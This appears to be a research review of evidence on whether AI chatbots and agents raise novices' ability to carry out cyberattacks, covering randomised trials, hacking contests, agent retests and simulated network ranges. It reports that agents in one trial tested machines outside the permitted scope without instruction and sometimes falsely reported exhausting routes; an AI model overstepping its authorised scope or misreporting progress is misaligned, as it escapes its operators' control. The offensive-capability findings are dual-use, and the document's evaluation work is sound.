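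Weak defences help only if the tool can exploit them, though. In Holm and Helgeson's tests, every machine accepted some kind of remote login, and some of the Linux machines had flaws that Metasploit could exploit, but Caldera still compromised very few machines. About three-quarters of the actions in its large library come from Atomic Red Team, a collection of small security tests. Many of these tests only leave traces for detection software to find, for example by opening the Windows calculator with raised permissions. That helps defenders check their alarms but doesn't advance an attack.

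Criminals don't seem to have used Caldera much, at least openly. The security company Hunt.io, which tracks Caldera servers on the internet, says in *MITRE Caldera* that confirmed malicious use is "rarely written up" and that most of the exposed servers belong to authorised exercises or laboratories. This is weak evidence that the prerequisites keep novices out, because criminals may prefer tools made for real intrusions, or investigators may seldom identify Caldera when they come across it.

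The most serious challenge to the old limit is that an attack may not need a fixed implant. Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) present *AttackMate*, a free tool that runs scripted attacks through ordinary connections and existing security tools instead of a standard implant. They built it so that training exercises would leave more realistic traces in a computer's logs. Its public library covers 76 of the 216 techniques that ATT&CK then listed, across 13 of the 14 tactics, including initial access. People write its scripts by hand, but its developers point out that any planning algorithm could generate them.

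AttackMate shows that attack planning doesn't have to depend on a standard implant. Its case study compared the traces attacks leave and didn't measure how often they succeed against antivirus software, so it doesn't show that a novice could get past a defended machine this way. Someone also has to write each script and install the other tools it uses.

An AI agent can take over much of that work. When Holm and Helgeson selected tools for their tests in 2024, they excluded two well-known systems based on language models because these still needed an operator with deep technical knowledge. Holm and Helgeson expected this need to shrink as the models improved, and general coding agents have since removed much of it.

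### Which limits still apply in 2026

Nearly all of these requirements apply to a novice who downloads Caldera. Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues still describe standard emulation tools as needing implants in place and antivirus software disabled, and as covering mainly the stages after the first intrusion. A better planner inside Caldera would not change these limits.

A novice with an AI agent no longer always needs the standard implant. They still need a foothold in the network, but gaining it can now be one of the agent's tasks. Zilberman and colleagues could leave initial access to other tools, but that division makes less sense when an agent can use those tools itself.

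Modest help at every stage can raise the overall chance of success as much as excellent help at one, and it leaves more room for later improvement. Take the novice who attacks the well-defended company with a 10% chance at each of the three stages. If an AI agent only doubles each chance, to 20%, overall success rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, as much as it did when the classical planner multiplied the chance of good planning by eight. The most that a perfect plan could achieve also rises, from 1% to 4%.

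Endpoint defences still matter when an agent works without a standard implant. They can react to what a program does as well as to which program it is, so the agent can still trigger an alarm, and an active defender may then shut it out. But defenders can no longer assume that the attack must depend on one well-known program that antivirus companies have had years to study.

Caldera needed administrator rights at the start, which limited it in Holm and Helgeson's tests, but not every automated attack planner has this requirement. Lore began from an ordinary user's account in half of their scenarios and still took over nearly every machine in about three hours.

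## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

The main experiments on uplift have used language models, so they are more relevant to the newer attack planners than to Caldera. The early experiments used chatbots that advised a person, while a trial from November 2026 used an AI agent that could carry out the steps itself.

### An early trial at Meta

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model would help people to hack. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were experts in hacking, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama as a chatbot.

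With the chatbot, novices completed 22% more phases of an attack and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with it, and one wrote that the AI was "as bad as I am". None of the differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the chatbot.

Everyone worked without AI first, so practice may explain even the novices' small gain. Other problems could have hidden a gain. Some volunteers were running late for meetings by the time they used AI, and some let the chatbot finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete output. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and that their design could detect only large effects.

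The trial tested a mid-2024 model for an hour in a chat window, so its result doesn't show what a novice can do with current AI.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned RAND to run a larger trial focused on attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of their 157 participants access to AI, while the other half worked without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

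The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Three were complete attack chains, which participants worked through as a series of questions. Even with eight hours for the harder chains, almost nobody finished them, with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. The speed gains and the estimates for finishing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

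The speed figures are also weak because they include only people who finished, and AI may have affected who did. If it helped some slower novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times would make AI look less useful than it was. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but not necessarily the people in each group who finished.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with a boost to execution, which would have helped equally at every stage. A classical planner offers a different kind of help, mostly after the attacker has gained a foothold. A novice who gets past only the first question has not broken into anything, but a good start might lead to more over weeks instead of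 hours.

Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models that sometimes refused. An attacker who switched to a more compliant model would lose less time to refusals.

### How much an insignificant result can hide

A difference is usually called significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the tool had no effect. When a result is not significant, chance could plausibly explain the difference, but the tool may still have an effect, because a small trial can easily miss a real one.

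A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose that novices finish a chain 20% of the time without AI and 38% of the time with it, an 18-point gain like the one RAND observed. Suppose also that half of the 157 participants were novices, which would put about 40 in each group. The 20% and the 40 are assumptions for illustration. The table shows the chance of a significant result for that gain and for a smaller one, using a standard two-sided comparison of two proportions.

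| Novices in each group | Power if AI raises success from 20% to 38% | Power if AI raises success from 20% to 25% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 24% | 7% |
| 40 | 42% | 8% |
| 100 | 81% | 13% |
| 200 | 98% | 22% |

With 40 novices in each group, the trial would miss the larger gain more than half the time. The researchers would need almost 200 novices, more than everyone in the whole trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would almost always miss the five-point gain, which could still mean many extra break-ins.

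Under the same assumptions, an observed gain of 18 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 37 points, so the data would be compatible with no benefit or with twice the observed benefit. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If there were also 40 technical participants in each group, and AI raised their success from 50% to 55%, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have an interval from about −16 to 42. Aguirre and colleagues are right to call their evidence of higher uplift among novices limited.

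On the harder chains, a trial can also miss a real effect. If none of 40 novices without AI finishes a chain, at least six of the 40 with AI must finish it for the difference to be significant on a standard exact test. If AI raised each novice's chance of finishing from zero to 5%, only two of the 40 would finish on average, and the difference would almost certainly not be significant even though AI had given them a new capability.

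The near-total failure on the trial's harder chains is still good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not let most novices carry out a difficult attack in a day. If none of 40 novices finishes a chain with AI, their true chance of success is probably below about 7%, so the trial can't rule out a success rate of one in twenty.

For new causal claims, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. In the example, this would cut the power with 40 novices per group from 42% to about 15%. The stricter threshold makes false positives less likely, but someone assessing a danger may worry more about missing a real effect. That is a reason to consider the whole confidence interval as well as whether the result is significant.

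### When the AI does the work

A much smaller trial found a large and clearly significant effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, the authorised search for ways into a system. The researchers matched them into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with an AI agent. The other member could not use any language model. The agent was Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model the researchers picked partly because it seldom refused authorised work.

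All participants had eight hours to explore identical copies of a network, which had one zone reachable from outside and three internal zones behind a firewall. They knew only the address of the entry point and which machines they had permission to test. Security experts then graded each weakness a participant demonstrated, from one point if it revealed minor information to eight if it gave complete control of a machine.

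| Result | With AI agent | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both the higher score and more findings. If the agent made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and 18 or more heads in 20 tosses come up about once in 5,000 tries.

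Forty people were enough partly because the effect was so large and partly because of the scoring. Nearly everyone failed RAND's harder chains, so most participants' results provided little information about how much AI helped. In this study, every participant at least gained a foothold in the outer zone, and points measured how much further each one went.

But these participants were not novices. Even the lowest of the trial's four experience levels required practical work on penetration tests, and only one pair was at that level. The result shows that an agent can add a great deal to what trained people achieve, but the trial didn't test how much the same agent would help someone who has never attempted an intrusion.

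It does give some idea of what such a person would have to contribute. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone once, for the same eight hours. It scored 76, more than the average for people who had its help, but it kept exploring one application in the outer zone and never reached an internal machine. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant sent it to a different one, and from there it got into the internal network.

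Some of the useful human decisions took little expertise. When one participant's agent reported that it had exhausted the possible routes, the participant told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. A persistent novice could have done the same. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. In a third case, a participant knew from experience that a step was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate, which led it to correct its approach. A novice probably wouldn't have noticed the delay. How much an agent helps novices depends on which kind of decision comes up more often, and finding that out would require a trial with novices.

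The agents also made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 people who reached internal machines with AI, 12 went through the same entry point. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that nobody with AI managed to exploit. Closing the entry point those 12 used might have stopped most of the people with AI, unless their agents had found another.

Users had only partial control over the agents. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI tested machines outside the permitted scope, compared with two of those without it, and in some cases the agent did this without instruction. Criminals have no permitted scope, but each stray action still gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, and a novice may not realise that the agent has taken it.

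### Does AI hinder beginners?

In November 2025, Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest in which teams competed on 36 challenges, either with AI agents under human supervision or without AI. The trade press summarized the contest as "Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies." According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 87 of the 120 active AI-assisted teams (about 73%) and 441 of the 958 active human-only teams (about 46%) solved at least one challenge.

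In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, "hinders" refers mainly to speed. Mitchell (2026) reported that weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, but that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges. A team can be slower than unaided teams because it spent a long time on a challenge it could never have solved without AI. That would still be a gain for an attacker, since a slow intrusion is usually better for them than a failed one.

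The figures for challenges solved show the opposite pattern from the headline. Across all active teams, the solve rate with AI was 3.2 times the rate without it. The ratio fell to 2.84 in the top quarter of the ranking, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. AI gave no visible advantage at the very top, where the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

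Hack The Box got the 3.2 by calculating a ratio for each challenge and then averaging the ratios, which can make the overall difference look larger than it is. In an invented example, AI-assisted teams solve an easy challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams 20%, while the rates for a hard one are 6% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 6, so the average is 4, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about 2.2 times as many challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the actual solve rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Much of the 3.2 seems to come from the many human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge and solved none.

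Those teams may not have been less able. Teams chose whether to enter as AI-assisted or human-only, and connecting an agent to the contest took some effort and technical knowledge. People who made that effort were perhaps more committed than people who signed up, looked at one challenge and left. The ranking doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how well teams did in the contest with any AI they used, not how skilled they were beforehand.

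A later contest suggests that strong teams are especially likely to adopt AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 competition for companies had registered an account for an AI agent. Hack The Box acknowledges that this association does not prove that the agents caused the better performance, and the same caution applies to NeuroGrid.

Even the speed results are uncertain. Hack The Box says AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, the source of the "1.4 times" figure in press reports. Help Net Security says the AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box used median times, so the two may be using different averages, but neither explains the difference.

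Hack The Box also has a commercial interest, since its report recommends that companies invest in the kind of training it sells. The company calls the gains of entry-level users a "productivity illusion" because these users may solve more challenges without learning to check the AI's work. That is a sensible worry for an employer who wants to develop staff, but it matters less for uplift, which depends on what people get done. A contest that counts solved challenges also doesn't measure learning, so the data can't show how common the illusion is.

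Better evidence on beginners comes from an experiment on one component of hacking, reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) gave two such tasks to 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person had AI help on one task, chosen at random, and did the tasks in random order. This randomisation avoids the flaw in Meta's trial, where practice favoured the AI condition.

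AI raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level. The experts' rate hardly changed, and some did worse because they followed false suggestions about where a program was vulnerable. The novices, such as students who had taken relevant courses, had already used language models for this work, so they were well above the bottom of the STIX scale. Understanding a program is also only part of exploiting it.

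None of these results is conclusive on its own, but they mostly agree about how AI affects what people can complete. Novices gained more than experienced people in the Meta and RAND trials, though not significantly, and much more in the reverse-engineering experiment. In NeuroGrid, the advantage from AI shrank towards the top of the ranking. None of the results supports the idea that AI makes beginners less able to finish an attack. It is more plausible that AI slows some beginners down, especially if they can't tell when it is repeating itself without making progress.

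### What one novice can show

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* is a study, lasting almost a year, of one computer science student with about six years of work in IT, a single university course in security and no hacking experience. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework that lets a language model run standard security tools, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After some practice on beginners' challenges, she tried five challenges from Austria's national cybersecurity contest. For comparison, she and her supervisor surveyed 29 people who had attempted the same contest.

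She solved four of the five. The one rated hardest took her four hours, compared with an average of 7.7 hours among the respondents. A beginners' challenge took her seven hours, longer than any respondent needed, partly because the framework couldn't use a debugging tool properly and she had to do some calculations by hand. She gave up on the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours.

These results don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how the novice would have done without the framework. Nearly all the respondents who tried the three easier challenges solved them, so she might have solved some of them unaided. The respondents also weren't a group without AI, since only 31% said they had no experience of using it in their work. The comparison group for the hardest challenge had only four people. The two researchers, one of whom was the novice, reported no significance tests because one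 person's results can't be treated as a sample or an average.

Someone with no training in attack, using models that are now old, solved a challenge that only half of the few experienced people who tried it solved. One such case is enough to refute the claim that no novice could do this, but it can't show how often other novices would succeed, particularly those without this person's six years in IT.

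This single case also suggests how the framework helps. The student said that before the study she hadn't known how or where to start, and that the framework gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke problems into small steps. That fits RAND's finding that AI helps most at the beginning. She also said she could now do beginner-level tasks on her own. If that is common, some of the uplift will remain after people stop using the tool, and an experiment that gives people AI first and then takes it away will underestimate AI's effect.

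### What the designs secure and what they lose

The RAND trial avoids NeuroGrid's main weakness because it assigns AI access at random. Random assignment should give both groups similar numbers of people who are talented, determined or already good at getting answers from a chatbot. If the groups then perform differently by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely cause. A contest in which participants choose their own groups can't provide the same assurance, however much data it produces.

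This protection covers only the question the trial tested. RAND's estimate combines several models, and the newest may have helped more than the oldest. The estimate also applies only to the kind of people who volunteered. Volunteers in a legal exercise may give up sooner than criminals because they have different motives. If so, the success rates in both groups are too low to represent criminals. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because part of the "onboarding" gain may have come from the chatbot motivating volunteers, which a determined attacker wouldn't need.

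Short sessions can also make uplift look larger or smaller than it is. Given several weeks, people without AI might learn enough to narrow the gap on the easiest chain. On the harder chains, where eight hours was too little for almost everyone, more time might let the people with AI finish first and reveal a gap that the trial couldn't detect.

The biggest limitation is probably that participants used chatbots rather than AI agents. A chatbot can explain a step, but the novice still has to carry it out, recognise whether it worked and describe the result accurately enough to get good advice on the next step. An agent does most of this itself. When RAND later gave the same challenges to agents, the agents solved every one.

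Researchers have run similar experiments in biology. Language models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. For biology tasks that novices could do entirely at a computer, where hacking also mostly takes place, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

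The trial by Yu and colleagues gave experienced people an agent instead of a chatbot, while RAND tested novices with chatbots. Together, the two studies suggest that novices with agents would gain more than RAND's novices did. This is an inference across different tasks, people and models, so a randomised trial of novices with agents would be much stronger evidence.

The results of such a trial would also go out of date quickly. RAND published its results in May 2026, eight months after its first participants started, and by then AI agents had overtaken the chatbots it tested. Researchers could save time by reusing the challenges and the control group's results, and recruiting only a new group with AI for each generation of models. But the assignment to groups would then no longer be random, and the new volunteers might differ from the old ones in ways that look like uplift. For example,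 they would probably be better at using AI after another year of practice.

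## AI agents tested on a novice's instructions

Researchers can also test an AI agent without recruiting novices, by giving it only instructions that a novice could write and seeing how far it gets. If it succeeds, the skill must have come from the software, because the instructions contained none. These tests are much quicker than human trials, so their results are less out of date when they appear. But they measure what the agent can do, and inferring what novices gain requires further assumptions.

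### RAND's retest

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND published the clearest test of this kind in June 2026. All four researchers had worked on RAND's human trial. They gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code running on two publicly available Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 US dollars in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The researchers supervised it very little, mainly to get around processes that had hung.

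In the human trial, almost nobody finished the harder challenges in eight hours, even with a chatbot. Most people would have needed more time or would never have finished, so it would be misleading to call the agent eight times faster.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that novices will probably be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Attacks on unpatched systems can use flaws that are already public, but Opus 4.6 was much weaker at creating new attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that initially went only to selected organisations, succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. What a novice can achieve with a simple prompt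 therefore depends heavily on the model.

In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. The later model's result is hard to interpret, because without that help it might have solved the challenge more slowly or failed. Researchers can avoid this problem by restoring the target to its original state before each run. The earlier model's result is unaffected, so the incident doesn't undermine the finding that agents could solve the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that an agent could exploit what an earlier intruder left behind on a system that its owner had only partly repaired.

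The retest shows that an agent can solve these challenges, not how often it does. An agent that succeeds half the time will eventually solve them all if someone keeps restarting it, but a novice might give up after the first failure.

### What changed between the two studies

RAND's second study used newer models than its first, used agents instead of chatbots, and had no novices. The table shows which combinations RAND tested.

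| | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chatbot | Almost nobody finished the harder challenges | Not tested |
| Novice with an agent | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agent with minimal human help | Not tested | Agents solved every challenge |

RAND filled only two of the six cells, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. A university hacking contest provides some of the missing evidence. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 contestants, who had 24 hours to work on 17 new challenges and could use a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran four AI agents on the same challenges with the same three models.

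With Sonnet 4.5, a commercial security agent scored enough points for second place among the human teams, and Claude Code scored enough for third. The commercial agent ran for about four hours and cost less than 100 US dollars. With Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's human trial, it would have come fifth. So agents using pre-2026 models could beat most contestants, many of whom had a chatbot. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because they had up to three attempts at each challenge. Contestants outside the study may have had other AI tools or none.

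The choice of model still made a large difference. Claude Code solved three of the 17 challenges with Haiku 3.5, eight with Opus 4.1 and eleven with Sonnet 4.5. The software around the model mattered about as much, since the four agents solved between three and twelve challenges with Sonnet 4.5.

In the chat logs, people typically returned a command's output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested the command, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were mostly acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. Replacing such a user with an agent that runs commands itself might therefore help, because it saves a lot of time and loses little judgement.

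Replacing an expert makes a bigger difference. When the commercial agent's developers gave it occasional help on the five challenges it had failed, together they solved two. In one case, someone with reverse-engineering experience noticed that the agent was wasting effort on a program that couldn't run in its environment and suggested a different approach. A novice probably wouldn't have known to do that.

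All three changes probably contributed to the difference between RAND's studies. To separate their effects, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to chatbots or agents, with both older and newer models, and run each agent alone.

### Attack code for script kiddies

RAND's agents had to plan their attacks as well as carry them out. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, from the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tests a narrower ability, which is helping with one step of a task at a time. Its benchmark has eight tasks that a novice with few resources might try, covering five ATT&CK tactics. The researchers split each task into steps that look harmless on their own, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. They tested ten models from four families.

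The models rarely refused, although they recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most produced functionally complete code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini produced the code closest to ready for use.

The researchers had already done this planning by splitting the task into steps. The benchmark therefore supports the premise that software can supply working actions, but it doesn't test whether a novice could have produced the plan. RAND's retest addresses that question better because its prompts left the planning to the agent.

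Unlike RAND's retest, *Script Kiddie Uplift* also includes an experiment with people. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, using either AI-generated code or only the internet. Those with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If code made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. Another analysis estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with code would do better than one without it, where 50% means no difference. The researchers attribute this inconclusive result to having only eight tasks.

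Weaker performers gained most. Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be due to chance. If the ranking was based on performance without code, the low group would include some people who had a bad day and would tend to do better on their next attempt anyway. Even so, the result agrees with the trials in which novices gained more from AI than experienced people did.

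### From the agent's success to the novice's gain

The step from "the agent succeeds on simple prompts" to "novices gain" can be written as a formula. Suppose that a share s of novices can get the agent working on a target and keep it going until it finishes. Suppose also that everyone else does as well as they would have done without it. Then

uplift = s × (A − B)

where A is the agent's chance of success on simple instructions, and B is the chance that the novices who can use the agent would have succeeded with the best alternative.

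On RAND's harder challenges, the retest suggests that A is high, and the human trial suggests that B is close to zero even with a 2025 chatbot. If A is 100% and B is zero, the uplift equals s, so if only one novice in ten could manage the agent, the uplift would be ten percentage points on challenges that almost nobody finished before. On an easier challenge, where B might be 40%, the same share would give an uplift of only six points. The formula overstates the uplift if people who struggle with the agent waste time they could have spent on something else.

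RAND's retest does not measure s or the things that determine it, such as whether a novice can install the agent, choose a target, get past refusals, notice when something has gone wrong and keep trying.

Installation is probably the smallest of these obstacles. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting, but note that a chatbot can help them install it. Anthropic also offers Claude Code as a desktop application, so people no longer have to type commands into a terminal.

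Choosing a target is harder to assess, because the designers of a hacking challenge have already done it. They provide a machine with a weakness and define what counts as success. In ordinary use, people make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A novice who picks a well-protected company may fail with an agent that would have succeeded against a weaker target.

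The evidence on refusals is mixed. Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial encountered them, while the models in *Script Kiddie Uplift* rarely refused. Tang and colleagues found that 91% of the errors caused by AI safety restrictions occurred in the logs of people with little AI experience, which suggests that a novice's wording can make refusals more likely. Claude Code completed all of RAND's challenges, but these were only exercises. A model that helps with an exercise may still refuse to attack a named company, so refusals could stop more real attacks than this test implies.

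Novices also seem worse at recovering when something goes wrong. Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, users rated as novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Across all sessions, novices achieved verifiable success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

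These figures cover general work such as programming and data analysis, and compare novices with other users of the same tool. Novices could succeed half as often as experts and still gain more from it, if they would have achieved nothing without it. The ratings are also partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same conversations. A user whose session went badly may have looked less knowledgeable.

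Persistence doesn't help much if the novice only repeats the same request. The lowest-scoring teams in the university contest often gave the assistant the whole challenge repeatedly. According to Tang and colleagues, this worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for people new to AI.

Experience with AI may matter more than knowledge of hacking. Among contestants who knew little about hacking, 91% of those who had often used AI for security problems solved several challenges, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved at most one. The contestants chose their own level of AI use, so other differences may explain part of this gap. But if lack of AI experience is the main obstacle, s will rise as more people learn to use agents for ordinary work.

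Carlini and colleagues write that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. This shows that s is above zero for a very capable model, though engineers at an AI company know far more about computers and AI than most novices. Carlini and colleagues also don't say how many engineers tried and failed.

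### Whether researchers can imitate ignorance

To write a novice's prompt, a researcher has to leave out their own expertise. This is fairly easy for a single prompt but harder during a long run, when the researcher has to decide whether to step in. RAND's researchers dealt with hung processes, but a novice may not be able to tell a hung process from a slow one. Even a small amount of supervision can therefore involve expertise that the prompts leave out.

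The effect of the missing knowledge depends on how difficult the task is. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tested this on mathematical problems in which a model must prove a claim by exchanging messages with a verifier. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra prompts they had written to imitate users with different kinds of expertise. The model solved 9 of 40 problems with the basic prompt and 9 with a student's prompt, which suggested a general direction. It solved 14 with an engineer's prompt and 22 with an expert's prompt, which explained how the problem was constructed and gave a strategy for solving it.

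RAND's retest couldn't have found a difference like this, because Claude Code solved everything with simple prompts and an expert's prompts couldn't have improved the result. On harder targets, an expert might do much better than a novice with the same agent, as the experts in the mathematical test did.

Real novices also have mistaken beliefs, which are harder to imitate than missing knowledge. They may describe the problem wrongly, ask for the wrong thing or believe an agent that wrongly reports success. Tests of customer-service agents, in which a language model usually plays the customer, give some idea of how far an imitated user can differ from a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the customer's role.

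The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant information early, showed little real uncertainty and changed course after an agent's mistake instead of objecting as people would have. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. A researcher's imitation of a novice could have a similar fault, because even a short prompt is well written if it is clear.

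The error can also go the other way. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on challenging ones. The agents' success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Both studies concern models that imitate customers, so they are only indirect evidence about researchers who imitate would-be hackers.

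A fixed prompt also leaves out what a novice can learn along the way. One contestant in the study by Tang and colleagues had no experience in any category of the contest, but kept asking the assistant questions and used the answers in later requests. The contestant solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among people with no experience, but said their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

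A randomised trial that gave agents to real novices would answer these questions more directly, and it might not need to be large. Suppose half of novices could finish one of the harder challenges with an agent and none could without it. With 20 people in each group, the difference would be statistically significant more than 99% of the time. If only one novice in ten could finish with the agent, the difference would usually not be significant in a trial of that size.

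## Tests on simulated networks and against active defenders

AI agents solved all of RAND's challenges, so researchers can no longer use those challenges to find the agents' limits. Cyber ranges are harder. A typical hacking challenge involves one machine with a deliberately planted weakness. A range is a simulated network, often divided into zones, in which the attacker may have to pass through many machines to reach the target, while other machines are dead ends. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges because single challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do.

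Length alone makes a range difficult. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot retry would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement in a model can make an agent that usually fails on a range usually succeed.

### The layer that experts built

In 2025 language models mostly failed on networks with many machines. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, including one modelled on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. They counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one important machine or file. The best existing system, Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt the researchers had written with a security expert, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. The same model succeeded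 on 37 when it used Incalmo, a software layer built by the team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each.

With Incalmo, the model chooses a general task, such as moving to another machine or copying data out of the network. Ordinary programs, written by people who know how to do these things reliably, then carry it out. Incalmo also records what the attack has found, suggests possible routes and keeps control of captured machines.

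Singer and colleagues examined the logs of unaided models to find out why the models needed this help. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the tasks the models tried were irrelevant to the goal. They also carried out 6–41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. A single error could end an attack, because a model that failed to capture one machine never discovered the weaknesses beyond it.

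The choice of model mattered much less with the layer. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, could use it to attack most of the networks, and Singer and colleagues concluded that Incalmo's structure mattered more than the model's size.

Much of the skill was therefore in the scaffolding. Adding an expert's advice to the prompt was not enough, but using working code written by experts raised the number of successes from 3 to 37. The researchers published the code, so a novice could in principle use it without having the skill to write it.

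A novice attacking a real company in 2025 would probably still have needed an expert to adapt Incalmo's tools and implants. Anthropic described an earlier version of Incalmo that fully compromised five of ten simulated networks and partly compromised four. Anthropic said the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and that someone would have to add new ones to threaten real networks. Incalmo also took its implants from Caldera, and antivirus products had detected Caldera's standard implant in earlier tests.

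### Newer models without the layer

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested a newer agent without the layer on eight of Incalmo's test scenarios. With an hour for each, it captured 67 of the 164 hidden tokens (41%), solving all the small and medium-sized networks. The agent ran on the Cybersecurity AI framework. The systems that Singer and colleagues had found largely unable to attack such networks included an earlier combination of that framework with Sonnet 4.

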